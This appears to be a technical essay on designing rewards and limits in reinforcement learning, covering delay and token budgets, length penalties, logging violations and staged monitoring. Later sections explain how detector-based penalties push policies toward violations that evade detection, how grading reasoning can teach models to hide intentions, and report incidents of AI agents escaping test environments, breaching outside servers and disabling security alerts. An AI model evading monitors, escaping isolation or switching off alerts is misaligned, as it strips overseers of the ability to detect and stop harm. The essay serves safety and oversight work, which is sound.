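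Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the hidden costs from when episodes end, then discount future reward according to the predicted risk of termination. Their policy for the human observer has to consider the whole episode, because the same braking is riskier when the passenger is already annoyed. In Constraints as Terminations, by contrast, designers choose the limits, and $\delta$ depends on the size of the current violation.

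A car that earns positive reward for driving loses future reward whenever the passenger takes over, so training favours any behaviour that makes a takeover less likely. This includes braking more smoothly, but also braking hard only when the passenger is looking at a phone, if the car can detect this. Designers can remove the incentive to avoid takeovers by treating them as truncation and estimating the reward that would have followed. Takeovers then no longer discourage hard braking, so the designers have to penalize it separately.

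## Limits on delay, tokens and steps

A clock is easier to model than a car passenger, but delay depends on more than the policy. Suppose the telephone agent writes a 60-token answer on a server that produces 50 tokens per second. The answer takes 1.2 seconds, which is within the two-second limit. If other jobs slow the server to 25 tokens per second, the same answer takes 2.4 seconds, and a program that subtracts points for exceeding the limit penalizes the agent for the server's load.

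When load varies at random, these errors mostly average out over many attempts, although they make training noisier. A constant speed difference between the training machines and the live ones doesn't average out. With a two-second limit, an agent that always trains at 25 tokens per second learns to keep its answers under 50 tokens, even if the live server runs at 50 tokens per second and could give callers answers twice as long.

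### Replacing the clock with a count

Designers can avoid this problem by limiting a proxy for delay that the agent controls, such as the number of tokens it writes, steps it takes or calls it makes to other programs.

Token count is a good proxy for delay when a model writes one answer at a time. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models to write shorter answers and timed them on a single graphics processor. On questions from AIME 2024, the smaller model's answers became 79% shorter and arrived 79% sooner, after 12 seconds instead of 59. The larger model's answers became 76% shorter and arrived 75% sooner.

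Total tokens are not a reliable proxy for delay when a model writes answers in parallel. The smaller model took 52 seconds to write 128 answers to the same question, about four times as long as it took to write one. Under a limit on total tokens, those answers would count as 128 times as slow as one.

A token also costs less to read than to write. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) compares ways of organizing calls to a language model under a fixed budget. It counts each token the model reads as 0.17 of a token it writes, the ratio of their prices. A call that reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500 therefore counts as about 1,520 written tokens instead of 6,500. A company that cares about delay could base the ratio on measured times instead of prices.

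Designers who start from a time limit have to convert it into a count, such as a number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for two programming tests that limit clock time or turns. The researchers ran their own agents and recorded how many tokens each had used when it reached the published limit. The telephone company could likewise run its agent on the live servers and record how many tokens the agent writes in two seconds. The company would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model or the hardware.

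### When to mask a timeout

Some timeouts are not the agent's fault. If a database in the training cluster freezes for three seconds, every answer that needs it is late, and a penalty only adds noise, so it is reasonable to mask the attempt. If the agent was late because it requested five slow lookups, the penalty should stand. To tell these cases apart, the program needs separate timings for waiting, lookups and writing.

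Masking is less suitable if the live service has the same fault. An agent that never trains on episodes where the database freezes won't learn to send a holding message when that happens during a call.

Masking can also reward the behaviour that causes timeouts. Suppose an agent can give quick or thorough answers. Quick answers always finish within the limit, and 60% of them are right. Thorough answers are always right if they finish, but only 30% finish within the limit. In a group of 10 quick and 10 thorough attempts, 6 quick answers and 3 thorough ones succeed. The table shows the total advantage of each kind of answer, without dividing by the standard deviation.

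| Treatment of late answers | Quick answers | Thorough answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Masked and left out of the mean | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Masked but counted as 0 in the mean | +1.5 | +1.65 |

If late answers earn nothing, training favours quick answers, which succeed twice as often as thorough ones. If the program masks late answers and leaves them out of the mean, the remaining thorough answers are all correct, so training favours the thorough method even though it usually fails. If the program masks late answers but still counts them in the mean, training encourages both methods, and the thorough one slightly more.

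kalomaze (2026), in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, makes a similar objection to the masking in *DAPO*. The post points out that *DAPO* calculates advantages before it removes the over-long answers, as in the last row of the table. It also argues that harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so masking removes many of the attempts from which a model could learn to solve them. The documentation of verl, a training library, adds that the best *DAPO* run did not use masking.

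kalomaze suspects that masking also contributed to a failure in Open-R1, a public project in which rewards rose during training while test scores fell. The project's developers reported that larger batches fixed the problem, and the post concedes that too many things differed between runs to prove that masking was the cause. The objection is strongest for delays that users will also experience. It has little force against masking a crash that can only happen in the training cluster.

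### A delay limit in a radio network

Delay in a mobile network depends on how many people are using it. In *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization*, Tehrani and Alsoliman (2025) trained a controller for a virtual operator, a company that rents radio capacity instead of owning a network. The controller decides once per second how many blocks of capacity to rent. In the main comparison, it had to rent as few as possible while delivering at least 90% of data packets within 5 milliseconds.

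The controller's inputs include recent delays, signal quality and the ratio of demand to capacity, so it can rent more when traffic is heavy. The telephone agent could similarly receive the server's current speed as an input and write shorter answers when the server is slow.

The obvious reward subtracts the number of blocks $N$ and adds a weighted term for the share of packets on time, $P$:

$$-N + \lambda(P - 0.9)$$

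This is the Lagrangian formula for a percentile limit. But when capacity is very low, every packet is late, and one more block doesn't change that. Suppose $\lambda$ is 100 and 55 blocks are just enough to meet the limit, for a reward of −55. With 30 blocks and every packet late, the reward is −30 − 90 = −120. With 29 blocks it is −119, so the controller can keep increasing its reward by dropping one block at a time. It ends up renting none, for a reward of −90, which is 35 lower than the reward with 55 blocks.

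Tehrani and Alsoliman call this the "unlearnable region". They changed the reward so that extra capacity earns credit before any packet arrives on time. If $\Delta = P - 0.9$ is negative, the reward is

$$\gamma_n\Delta + e^{\zeta_n\Delta + \nu_n}N$$

The designers choose the constants $\gamma_n$, $\zeta_n$ and $\nu_n$. If $\zeta_n = -5$ and $\nu_n = -4$, each extra block adds about 1.6 to the reward while every packet is late, but only 0.02 when the limit is almost met. Once the controller meets the limit, a second formula applies, and each extra block lowers the reward. In the researchers' example, the old and new rewards both peak at 55 blocks, so the new reward makes the best choice easier to find without changing it.

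The table compares the trained controller with four alternatives in a simulation with changing traffic.

| Controller | Average blocks | Packets on time | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 90% limit | 56.2 | 89% | 3.0 ms |
| Trained on a mean delay of 5 ms | 54.8 | 75% | 4.9 ms |
| Simple rule: rent more after missing the limit, less after meeting it | 54.7 | 78% | 4.5 ms |
| Fixed capacity for average traffic | 60 | 72% | 6.0 ms |
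| Fixed capacity for peak traffic | 120 | 100% | 1.1 ms |

The controller trained on the mean met its target, but a quarter of its packets were late. The percentile controller used only 2.5% more capacity and cut the share of late packets to 11%, narrowly missing its own target. A controller trained on a lower mean, perhaps 3 milliseconds, might have done as well, but designers would have had to find that number by trial and error.

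Tehrani and Alsoliman did not include a controller trained on the original reward in this comparison, so their case for the new reward rests mainly on the argument above. The argument also applies to other delay limits. If the telephone agent takes ten seconds for every answer and the penalty is the same for every late answer, reducing the time to six seconds doesn't increase its reward, because six seconds is still late.

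### Limits on the length of an answer

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers longer. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, one reason is that extra reasoning can slightly increase the chance of success. Cutting answers off at a maximum length during training can leave the model with many failures and little information about how to shorten its answers.

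The graded penalty in *DAPO* addresses this by starting before the maximum. For an answer of $L$ tokens, a maximum of $L_{\max}$ and a warning zone of $L_s$ tokens, the penalty is

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{L - (L_{\max} - L_s)}{L_s},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Suppose the maximum is 20,000 tokens and the warning zone is the last 4,000. An answer of 16,000 tokens loses nothing, and one of 18,000 loses half a point. Since *DAPO* gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a right answer of 18,000 tokens still scores 0.5. The model can learn from the difference between 17,000 and 19,000 tokens, which masking would ignore.

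Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the training method matters more than the shape of the penalty. They used the plainest rule, in which any answer longer than 4,000 tokens earns nothing, and found three problems with it:

- **Uneven scores.** Cutting answers off made the advantages more variable, and dividing by each group's standard deviation could exaggerate chance differences. The researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which improved accuracy by about three percentage points at the same length.
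- **Too little exploration.** Clipping often stopped training from making unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" more common, although these words often begin a new line of reasoning. The researchers raised the upper clipping limit.
- **Groups without contrast.** At the start of training, all 16 attempts earned nothing on almost half of the questions. Later, all 16 succeeded on nearly 40%. The easy questions then dominated, and the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what it was allowed. The researchers discarded both kinds of group, as in *DAPO*.

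With these changes, the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on all five mathematics tests. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so the model wrote short answers even though they were not cut off at 4,000. The average doesn't show how many answers exceeded 4,000 tokens.

The researchers tried several more elaborate penalties with the same training method. These balanced accuracy and length differently, but none was clearly better than the plain cut-off. On a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, however, the method cut answer length by more than half but lowered the AIME score from 66.4 to 63.5. The researchers blamed the public training questions, which they considered too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, multiplied by 0.7, to the original model.

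A length penalty can also teach a model to guess quickly when a question looks hard, if long wrong answers score less than short wrong ones. *Shorten After You're Right*, by Yuan, Xie and colleagues, therefore penalizes length only when the answer is right.

### Ten ways to enforce a budget

An agent that uses tools has to spread its budget over many actions, whereas a mathematics model writes one answer. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford compared ten rewards for such agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5 language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent runs errands by writing Python programs that call simulated apps, such as music and payment services. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and handles objects.

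In AppWorld, the budget limited steps, tokens or app calls. Each program counted as one step, however many calls it made. In BabyAI, the budget limited turns. The agent read its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after each step.

The researchers based the AppWorld budgets on the resource use of an agent trained only for task success. They chose six budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of that use. For the larger model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. They trained a separate policy for each combination of model, environment, resource and reward, and each policy had to handle all six budgets.

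The table's middle columns give each reward's value for an attempt that overspends by using 30 steps on a budget of 20. The last column gives the shortfall in within-budget success relative to the best of the ten methods at each budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| Reward | Response to overspending | Success in 30 steps | Failure in 30 steps | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
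| Dual | Adjusted penalty up to 0.5 plus graded penalty up to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | Reward becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Cost for every step, starting with the first | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Graded penalty that approaches 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | Graded penalty that begins before the limit | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | Reward for success shrinks exponentially | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
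| Gate-Neg | Reward becomes −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Adjusted penalty up to 1 | 0 | −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Program stops the attempt at the limit | none | none | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Graded penalty up to 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

The figures for Dual and Rate assume that the adjusted penalty has reached its maximum. Eight of the ten rewards give 1 for a success within the budget and 0 for a failure. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid also penalize resource use within the budget.

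#### Why the combined penalty did well

Linear-Mag adapts *DAPO*'s graded penalty, but starts it at the limit and reaches the maximum at twice the budget. A late success always earns at least 0.5, which is more than an on-time failure earns. The agent therefore gains by finishing the task however far it goes over budget, which is a plausible reason for Linear-Mag's poor result.

Rate raises its penalty at each budget when more than 5% of attempts overspend there. It gives every overspending attempt the same penalty, which cancels out if the whole group overspends. Dual adds a graded penalty to solve this problem. Its reward for overspending is

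$$R - \Lambda - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}(c-1,\,0,\,1)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\Lambda$ is the adjusted penalty for that budget, and $c$ is the amount used divided by the budget. Suppose every attempt fails and exceeds a budget of 10 steps. Rate would score an attempt that uses 12 steps the same as one that uses 20, but the graded part subtracts 0.1 points from the first and 0.5 from the second, so the agent can still learn to use fewer steps.

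Rate also starts slowly. Its penalty begins at zero and, for the larger model, can rise by at most 0.057 points per update, so it takes at least 18 of the 120 updates to reach the maximum. Dual's graded part, by contrast, works from the first update.

#### Why a reward of −1 makes the agent cautious

Gate-Neg generally gave the best natural compliance, but its shortfall in success was almost twice Gate's. Suppose an AppWorld agent is close to its limit and has a probability $q$ of succeeding in time if it continues. Otherwise it will overspend. It can also stop now and accept a failure worth 0. Under Gate, continuing is worth $q$, so the agent should always continue. Under Gate-Neg, continuing is worth

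$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

The agent should therefore stop whenever its chance of success is below 50%. At 40%, stopping gives up 40 successes per 100 attempts to avoid 60 violations. Lamb and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the penalty makes the agent hesitant near the limit.

If a separate program will stop the agent at the limit, giving up early only reduces the number of successes, so Gate is the better choice. If nothing else enforces the limit and exceeding it has serious consequences, staying within it more often may be worth the lost successes.

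#### What a cut-off leaves out

Neither Gate nor Trunc gives credit for work beyond the limit, but Trunc's shortfall was more than twice as large as Gate's. Under Gate, an attempt that exceeds the limit continues and earns 0. If another attempt in the group succeeds within the limit, training makes every action in the over-limit attempt less likely, including those after the limit. Trunc stops the attempt at the limit, so the agent never takes those later actions and can't learn to avoid them. With Sigmoid-Gate and other graded rewards, the agent can also learn from a late success, which shows it how to solve the task even if it needs to work faster.

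A cut-off does save computing time. If an attempt would take 40 steps on a budget of 10, Trunc skips the last 30. Liu, Dong and colleagues found the same saving in mathematics training, where a plain cut-off competed well with other penalties. Their result is compatible with the AppWorld one, because their model wrote a single answer under one fixed limit, while the agents in AppWorld had to adapt to six budgets.

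A cut-off keeps every training attempt within the budget, even if the agent would never have stopped by itself. Developers therefore can't tell from compliance in training whether the agent would stay within the budget without the cut-off. To find out, they have to remove it in testing and count how often the agent still finishes in time.

#### What the agents learned

Before the additional training, agents often failed to complete tasks within a budget even when told what it was. The larger model succeeded within a generous budget of 36 steps in only 37% of AppWorld attempts, and the smaller one in 19%. Training on task success alone raised these rates, but the agents still complied poorly with their budgets. The better budget rewards improved both success within budget and compliance, and the agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training. Agents trained with step budgets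 in AppWorld kept much of this advantage on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training.

Part of the improvement came from putting more calls into each step, as the instructions advised. On a budget of 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step under Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual, compared with about one after training on success alone. This is a sensible way to save steps, but it doesn't reduce the load on the apps, so designers who want fewer calls would do better to limit calls themselves. In BabyAI, an agent can likewise put several moves into one turn, but it doesn't see the result until all are finished.

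No method always stayed within budget. When Gate and Gate-Neg agents overspent, the overruns were usually comparatively small, even though neither reward penalizes larger overruns more heavily. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off when the agent is in use.

The exact ranking is uncertain because most comparisons come from one training run per method. When the researchers repeated Linear-Mag with other random seeds, its success rate varied by about ten percentage points at some budgets. Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead of it at tight and medium budgets, so Linear-Mag's weakness there looks real, but the small gap between Dual and Gate may not be. The training program also removed much of the negative feedback to cap it at a quarter of each batch, which could affect some penalties more than others.

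The experiment covers two small models from one family, and its budgets are not safety limits. An extra step in AppWorld only uses some computing time, while an extra newton of force on a robot's joint can break the joint. The results are most useful for choosing a reward when occasionally exceeding a budget is tolerable, but they don't show which reward would keep an agent from doing something it must never do.

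### Length limits in production models

Developers of large commercial models use similar rewards. According to Lamb and colleagues, the −1 rule comes from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the penalty for each step comes from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

For agent tasks, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, trained a separate expert model for each level of effort, using rewards that change abruptly at a threshold. It then distilled the experts into one model by training that model to imitate them. According to the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), maximum effort is the default, and low and high levels will follow. The company's documentation says that lower levels will reduce both reasoning tokens and response time.

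Separate experts avoid one difficulty of the Apple and Oxford experiment, because each learns only one effort level. But a model distilled from an expert may not match the expert's compliance exactly, so developers who use this method should measure natural compliance again after distillation, at every effort level they offer.

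## Recording violations without acting on them

Logging violations without ending the episode or changing the reward lets developers track, throughout training, how often the policy complies when violations carry no penalty. The episode also continues after a violation, so the policy can learn how to recover. A large penalty for a single violation can obscure the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, and logging avoids this problem.

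False alarms also do less harm when violations are only logged, because they take time to check but don't affect training. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a violation, then out of 100,000 attempts the detector flags 90 real violations and 999 compliant attempts. Penalizing every flagged attempt would punish about 11 compliant attempts for each real violation. If the false alarms are random, these penalties mostly add noise to the training. But if the detector tends to flag any conversation that mentions a password, the telephone agent may learn to avoid the subject, even with customers who need a new password.

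Developers can also correct a log for known errors. If the detector catches a share $d$ of violations and flags a share $f$ of compliant attempts, they can estimate the true violation rate as

$$\frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{d - f}$$

If the detector above flags 5.45% of attempts, the estimated violation rate is (0.0545 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 5%. Developers can also run a better detector on old records, but they can't easily undo the effect of a mistaken penalty on the policy.

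The correction is valid only while $d$ and $f$ stay the same, which is a good reason to keep the detector out of the reward. If the policy gains nothing by escaping detection, a change in the flagged rate probably reflects a change in behaviour. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company's researchers track signs of unintended behaviour from one training step to the next and use them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. They acknowledge that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block actions limit what they can learn about how a model would act without them.

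### Whether logging is neutral

Logging violations doesn't change the reward, so it seems to leave the policy's tendency to cross the limit unchanged, though the task reward may already favour violations.

Suppose a program makes eight attempts at a task. Two violate a limit, and both succeed. The other six comply, and two of those succeed. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.5. The table shows the advantages, not divided by the standard deviation.

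| Response | Violators | Compliers that succeed | Compliers that fail | Average complier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| Violators earn 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.08 |

With logging only, training makes violations more likely, although nobody rewarded them directly. If violators earn nothing, training makes them less likely.

More generally, let $v$ be the share of attempts that violate the limit, $s_v$ the success rate of violators and $s_c$ the success rate of compliers. With logging only, the average advantages are

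$$\text{violators: } (1-v)(s_v - s_c), \qquad \text{compliers: } -v(s_v - s_c)$$

When violations are logged but not penalized, their frequency stays the same only if violating and compliant attempts succeed equally often. Training makes violations less common if they hinder the task, as falling does for a walking robot, and more common if they help. Giving violating attempts zero reward is enough to discourage violations as long as some compliant attempts succeed. If none do, every attempt earns 0 and the policy learns nothing, so designers would need a negative reward for violations.

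The effect can build up quickly. If each update multiplies the odds of a violation by 1.1, a violation rate of 25% rises to 46% after 10 updates, 69% after 20 and 85% after 30. Developers who read the log will notice the increase and can infer that violations probably help with the task.

Logging violations for too long before acting on them can make a later penalty less effective, because the violation rate may rise in the meantime. At a violation rate of 85%, about 27% of groups of eight attempts contain no compliant attempt. A fixed penalty cancels out in those groups because every attempt receives it. At 95%, the share of such groups is 66%.

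### Penalties that depend on a detector

The main argument against penalizing violations starts from four premises:

- The penalty depends on the detector's verdict and not on the violation itself.
- The detector misses some kinds of violation more often than others.
- The policy sometimes produces the kinds that the detector tends to miss.
- These violations still earn whatever extra task reward they bring.

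If all four are true, training shifts the policy toward violations that the detector misses. This happens even if the policy has no information about the detector, because the missed violations score higher.

Suppose a violation gains 2 points of reward, and the detector catches 90% of conspicuous violations but only 10% of inconspicuous ones. With a penalty of 5 points for each detected violation, a conspicuous violation lowers the expected reward by 2.5 points (2 − 4.5 = −2.5), but an inconspicuous one still raises it by 1.5 points (2 − 0.5 = 1.5).

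At first, 20% of attempts contain a conspicuous violation and 5% contain an inconspicuous one. The detector flags 18.5% of attempts. If training replaces all the conspicuous violations with inconspicuous ones, the detector flags only 2.5%. Recorded violations fall by more than 85%, but a quarter of attempts still break the limit.

By the $g/p$ rule, the penalty has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points to deter the inconspicuous violations. Raising it from 5 to 15 points isn't enough, and it widens the difference in score between the two kinds of violation from 4 points to 12, which strengthens the pressure to switch to the inconspicuous kind. No penalty will deter a kind of violation that the detector never catches.

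The second premise doesn't hold for every detector. A clock directly measures whether an answer meets the telephone company's two-second limit, so the policy can't make a three-second answer appear on time. Designers can therefore penalize late answers with little risk of teaching the policy to hide them. The risk is greatest when the detector relies on the policy's own words, because training can change the words without changing the actions.

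Recording violations without acting on them matters for language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing bad intentions in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide them while much of the misbehaviour continues. OpenAI's researchers advise developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the reasoning of their most capable models.

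### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its training runs had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders. A grader is a language model that reads and scores an attempt, and the score affects the reward. OpenAI found the mistake after it built a system to detect such exposure and scanned earlier runs with it.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft of the disclosure and published an independent assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for the latter. Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

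OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. When OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, it again found no effect on the model's monitorability score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

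The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised about deploying these models.

These tests don't rule out small effects. Graders with slightly different instructions sometimes disagree anyway, so the comparison could have missed a change in 1% of scores. Over a very large training run, even weak pressure might change what a model writes.

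The review describes one way this could happen. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives it a worse score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the grading had suppressed such signs. If it had, monitors would probably still catch harmful actions, but researchers would have lost evidence about the model's goals.

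OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The reviewer found this convincing for the traits OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but wanted experiments on rare admissions of bad goals, which might change at a different speed.

The results are compatible with OpenAI's earlier warning, which was about strong, direct pressure. They make it unlikely that a small amount of accidental grading did great damage, but they don't show how much grading is safe. Accepting them also requires some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer said the disclosure would not convince a reader who assumed the company had reported its evidence selectively.

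### Keeping some detectors out of the reward

Designers can penalize actions and outcomes while keeping the model's reasoning and some detectors out of the reward. For the telephone agent, they would apply a penalty whenever the account system has no record of the required identity check, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. A second detector reads the reasoning, and its findings go only to the developers.

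The second detector can show when violations have merely changed form. Suppose it catches half of all violations, conspicuous or not. In the example above, it flags 12.5% of attempts both before and after training, while the rate flagged by the detector in the reward drops from 18.5% to 2.5%. This difference is a sign that the policy hasn't improved. If both rates had fallen by the same proportion, the developers could be more confident that the policy had improved.

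OpenAI's training follows a similar division. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. But when an attempt triggers one of its misalignment monitors, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. The company explained this in a post of 29 October 2026, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* summarizes.

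Masking flagged attempts also favours violations that escape detection. Suppose the monitor flags one of the two violating attempts in the group of eight, and the program leaves it out. Three of the remaining seven attempts succeed, so the mean is 0.43 and the violating attempt that the monitor missed gets an advantage of +0.57. Training reinforces that attempt but not the flagged one, so it favours whatever made the missed violation harder to detect.

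The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that flagging a violation doesn't remove any advantage it earned. If only the monitor can detect a certain kind of violation, training may make that kind more common even as the monitor records it. Developers then have to find a way to penalize the action itself or change the task so that the violation no longer helps.

Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect that reasoning because, as Redwood Research points out, training on the model's outputs can also change it. Companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so problems with the older models' reasoning can carry over. Developers can also make a detector less independent by choosing the version of a model that it flags least often, though a few such choices have far less influence than thousands of training updates.

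The model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledges that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Developers should therefore keep some detectors that rely on other evidence, such as network logs, out of the reward.

### What monitoring costs

Logging late answers requires only a clock and almost no computing power. Monitoring an agent that writes code and uses tools takes more, because other models have to read what it does. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that August, describes the changes. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI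 estimated that the system added 20% to the inference compute it monitored, though the figure varied between workloads. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, so the estimate doesn't mean that training as a whole needs 20% more computing power.

Checking in stages reduces the cost of monitoring. In the system OpenAI described in October, small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final stage compares the agent's records with network logs and other evidence.

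Suppose the first check takes 1 unit of work per attempt and the second takes 50. If the first check sends only 4% of attempts to the second, the average is 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 units per attempt, compared with 50 if the second check ran on every attempt. Designers can set the first check to flag too much, because a false alarm leads only to the second check, not to a penalty.

A first check that uses little compute can also miss violations. OpenAI therefore sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first check to the second, which helps to estimate how many violations the first check misses. If it misses 200, the sample will contain about 10, and if the reviewer recognises all 10, dividing by 0.05 gives an estimate of 200. But the sample is unlikely to catch any particular missed violation, which has only a 5% chance of being included. If the first check misses just 10 violations, there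 is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs go straight to the second check, so the 5% sample doesn't apply to them and can't measure what the second check misses. The reviewing model examines these runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work, so a long turn can delay detection. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

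People's time is also limited, and false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts on around the clock for all its work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, another report on the October post. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Most others are limited to working hours, and OpenAI has turned off alerts for its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent.

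### From an alert to a stop

A fast response to alerts is especially important during training, when developers know less about how a model will behave. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring at that stage than on the model's own good behaviour.

In August 2026, OpenAI set itself a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaced. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

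Pausing on an alert is a sensible default when incidents do much more harm than pauses. Suppose an unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm and a real incident that continues does 99. Pausing then has the lower expected harm when the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%.

On Sunday 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The timeline below comes from Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026).

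| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A reviewer sees the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run manually | 164 |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* also reports that an automatic stop should have halted the run but failed. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that this failure caused confusion about whether to stop the run.

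Most of the delay came after detection, so an instant alert would have saved at most 12 of the 164 minutes. If staff had paused the run at 10:32, 30 minutes after the alert, it would have stopped about two hours earlier. Developers therefore need to test the automatic stop as carefully as the detector, and decide in advance who will stop a run if the automatic stop fails.

Diario TI reports that at the end of October, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The safeguard would help when staff are absent or undecided, but only if the pause mechanism works.

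Slower incidents leave more time for people to respond. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself and could tune the monitors knowing what had happened. The incident itself began in evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so faster alerts would have helped only if the monitoring also covered those evaluations.

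Alerts also need a channel that the agent can't turn off. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

Stopping a training run does not have to change what the policy learns. If staff pause the entire run and later resume it from the same point, every attempt keeps its reward. But if the program ends only the flagged attempt and gives it 0 points, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and training again favours violations the monitor misses.

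## What repeated violations should change

A pause gives developers time to act on violations, but if they resume the run unchanged, the violations will probably continue. Developers first need to know whether the violations are more frequent or more serious than they planned for. They then need to find the cause, because a fix for one cause can make another worse. For example, if the detector is flagging compliant behaviour, a larger penalty does more damage.

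### How many violations are too many

Suppose a batch contains 1,024 episodes and the allowed violation rate is 1%. A policy that exactly meets the limit will produce about 10 violations per batch. If the episodes are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1024 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.2$$

Most batches will therefore contain between 4 and 16 violations. A batch with 20 is three standard deviations above the mean, so developers should investigate it. They shouldn't conclude much from one such batch in a long run, because about 1 batch in 235 will have 20 or more violations by chance. Two in a row are much stronger evidence that something has changed, since the chance of that is about 1 in 55,000.

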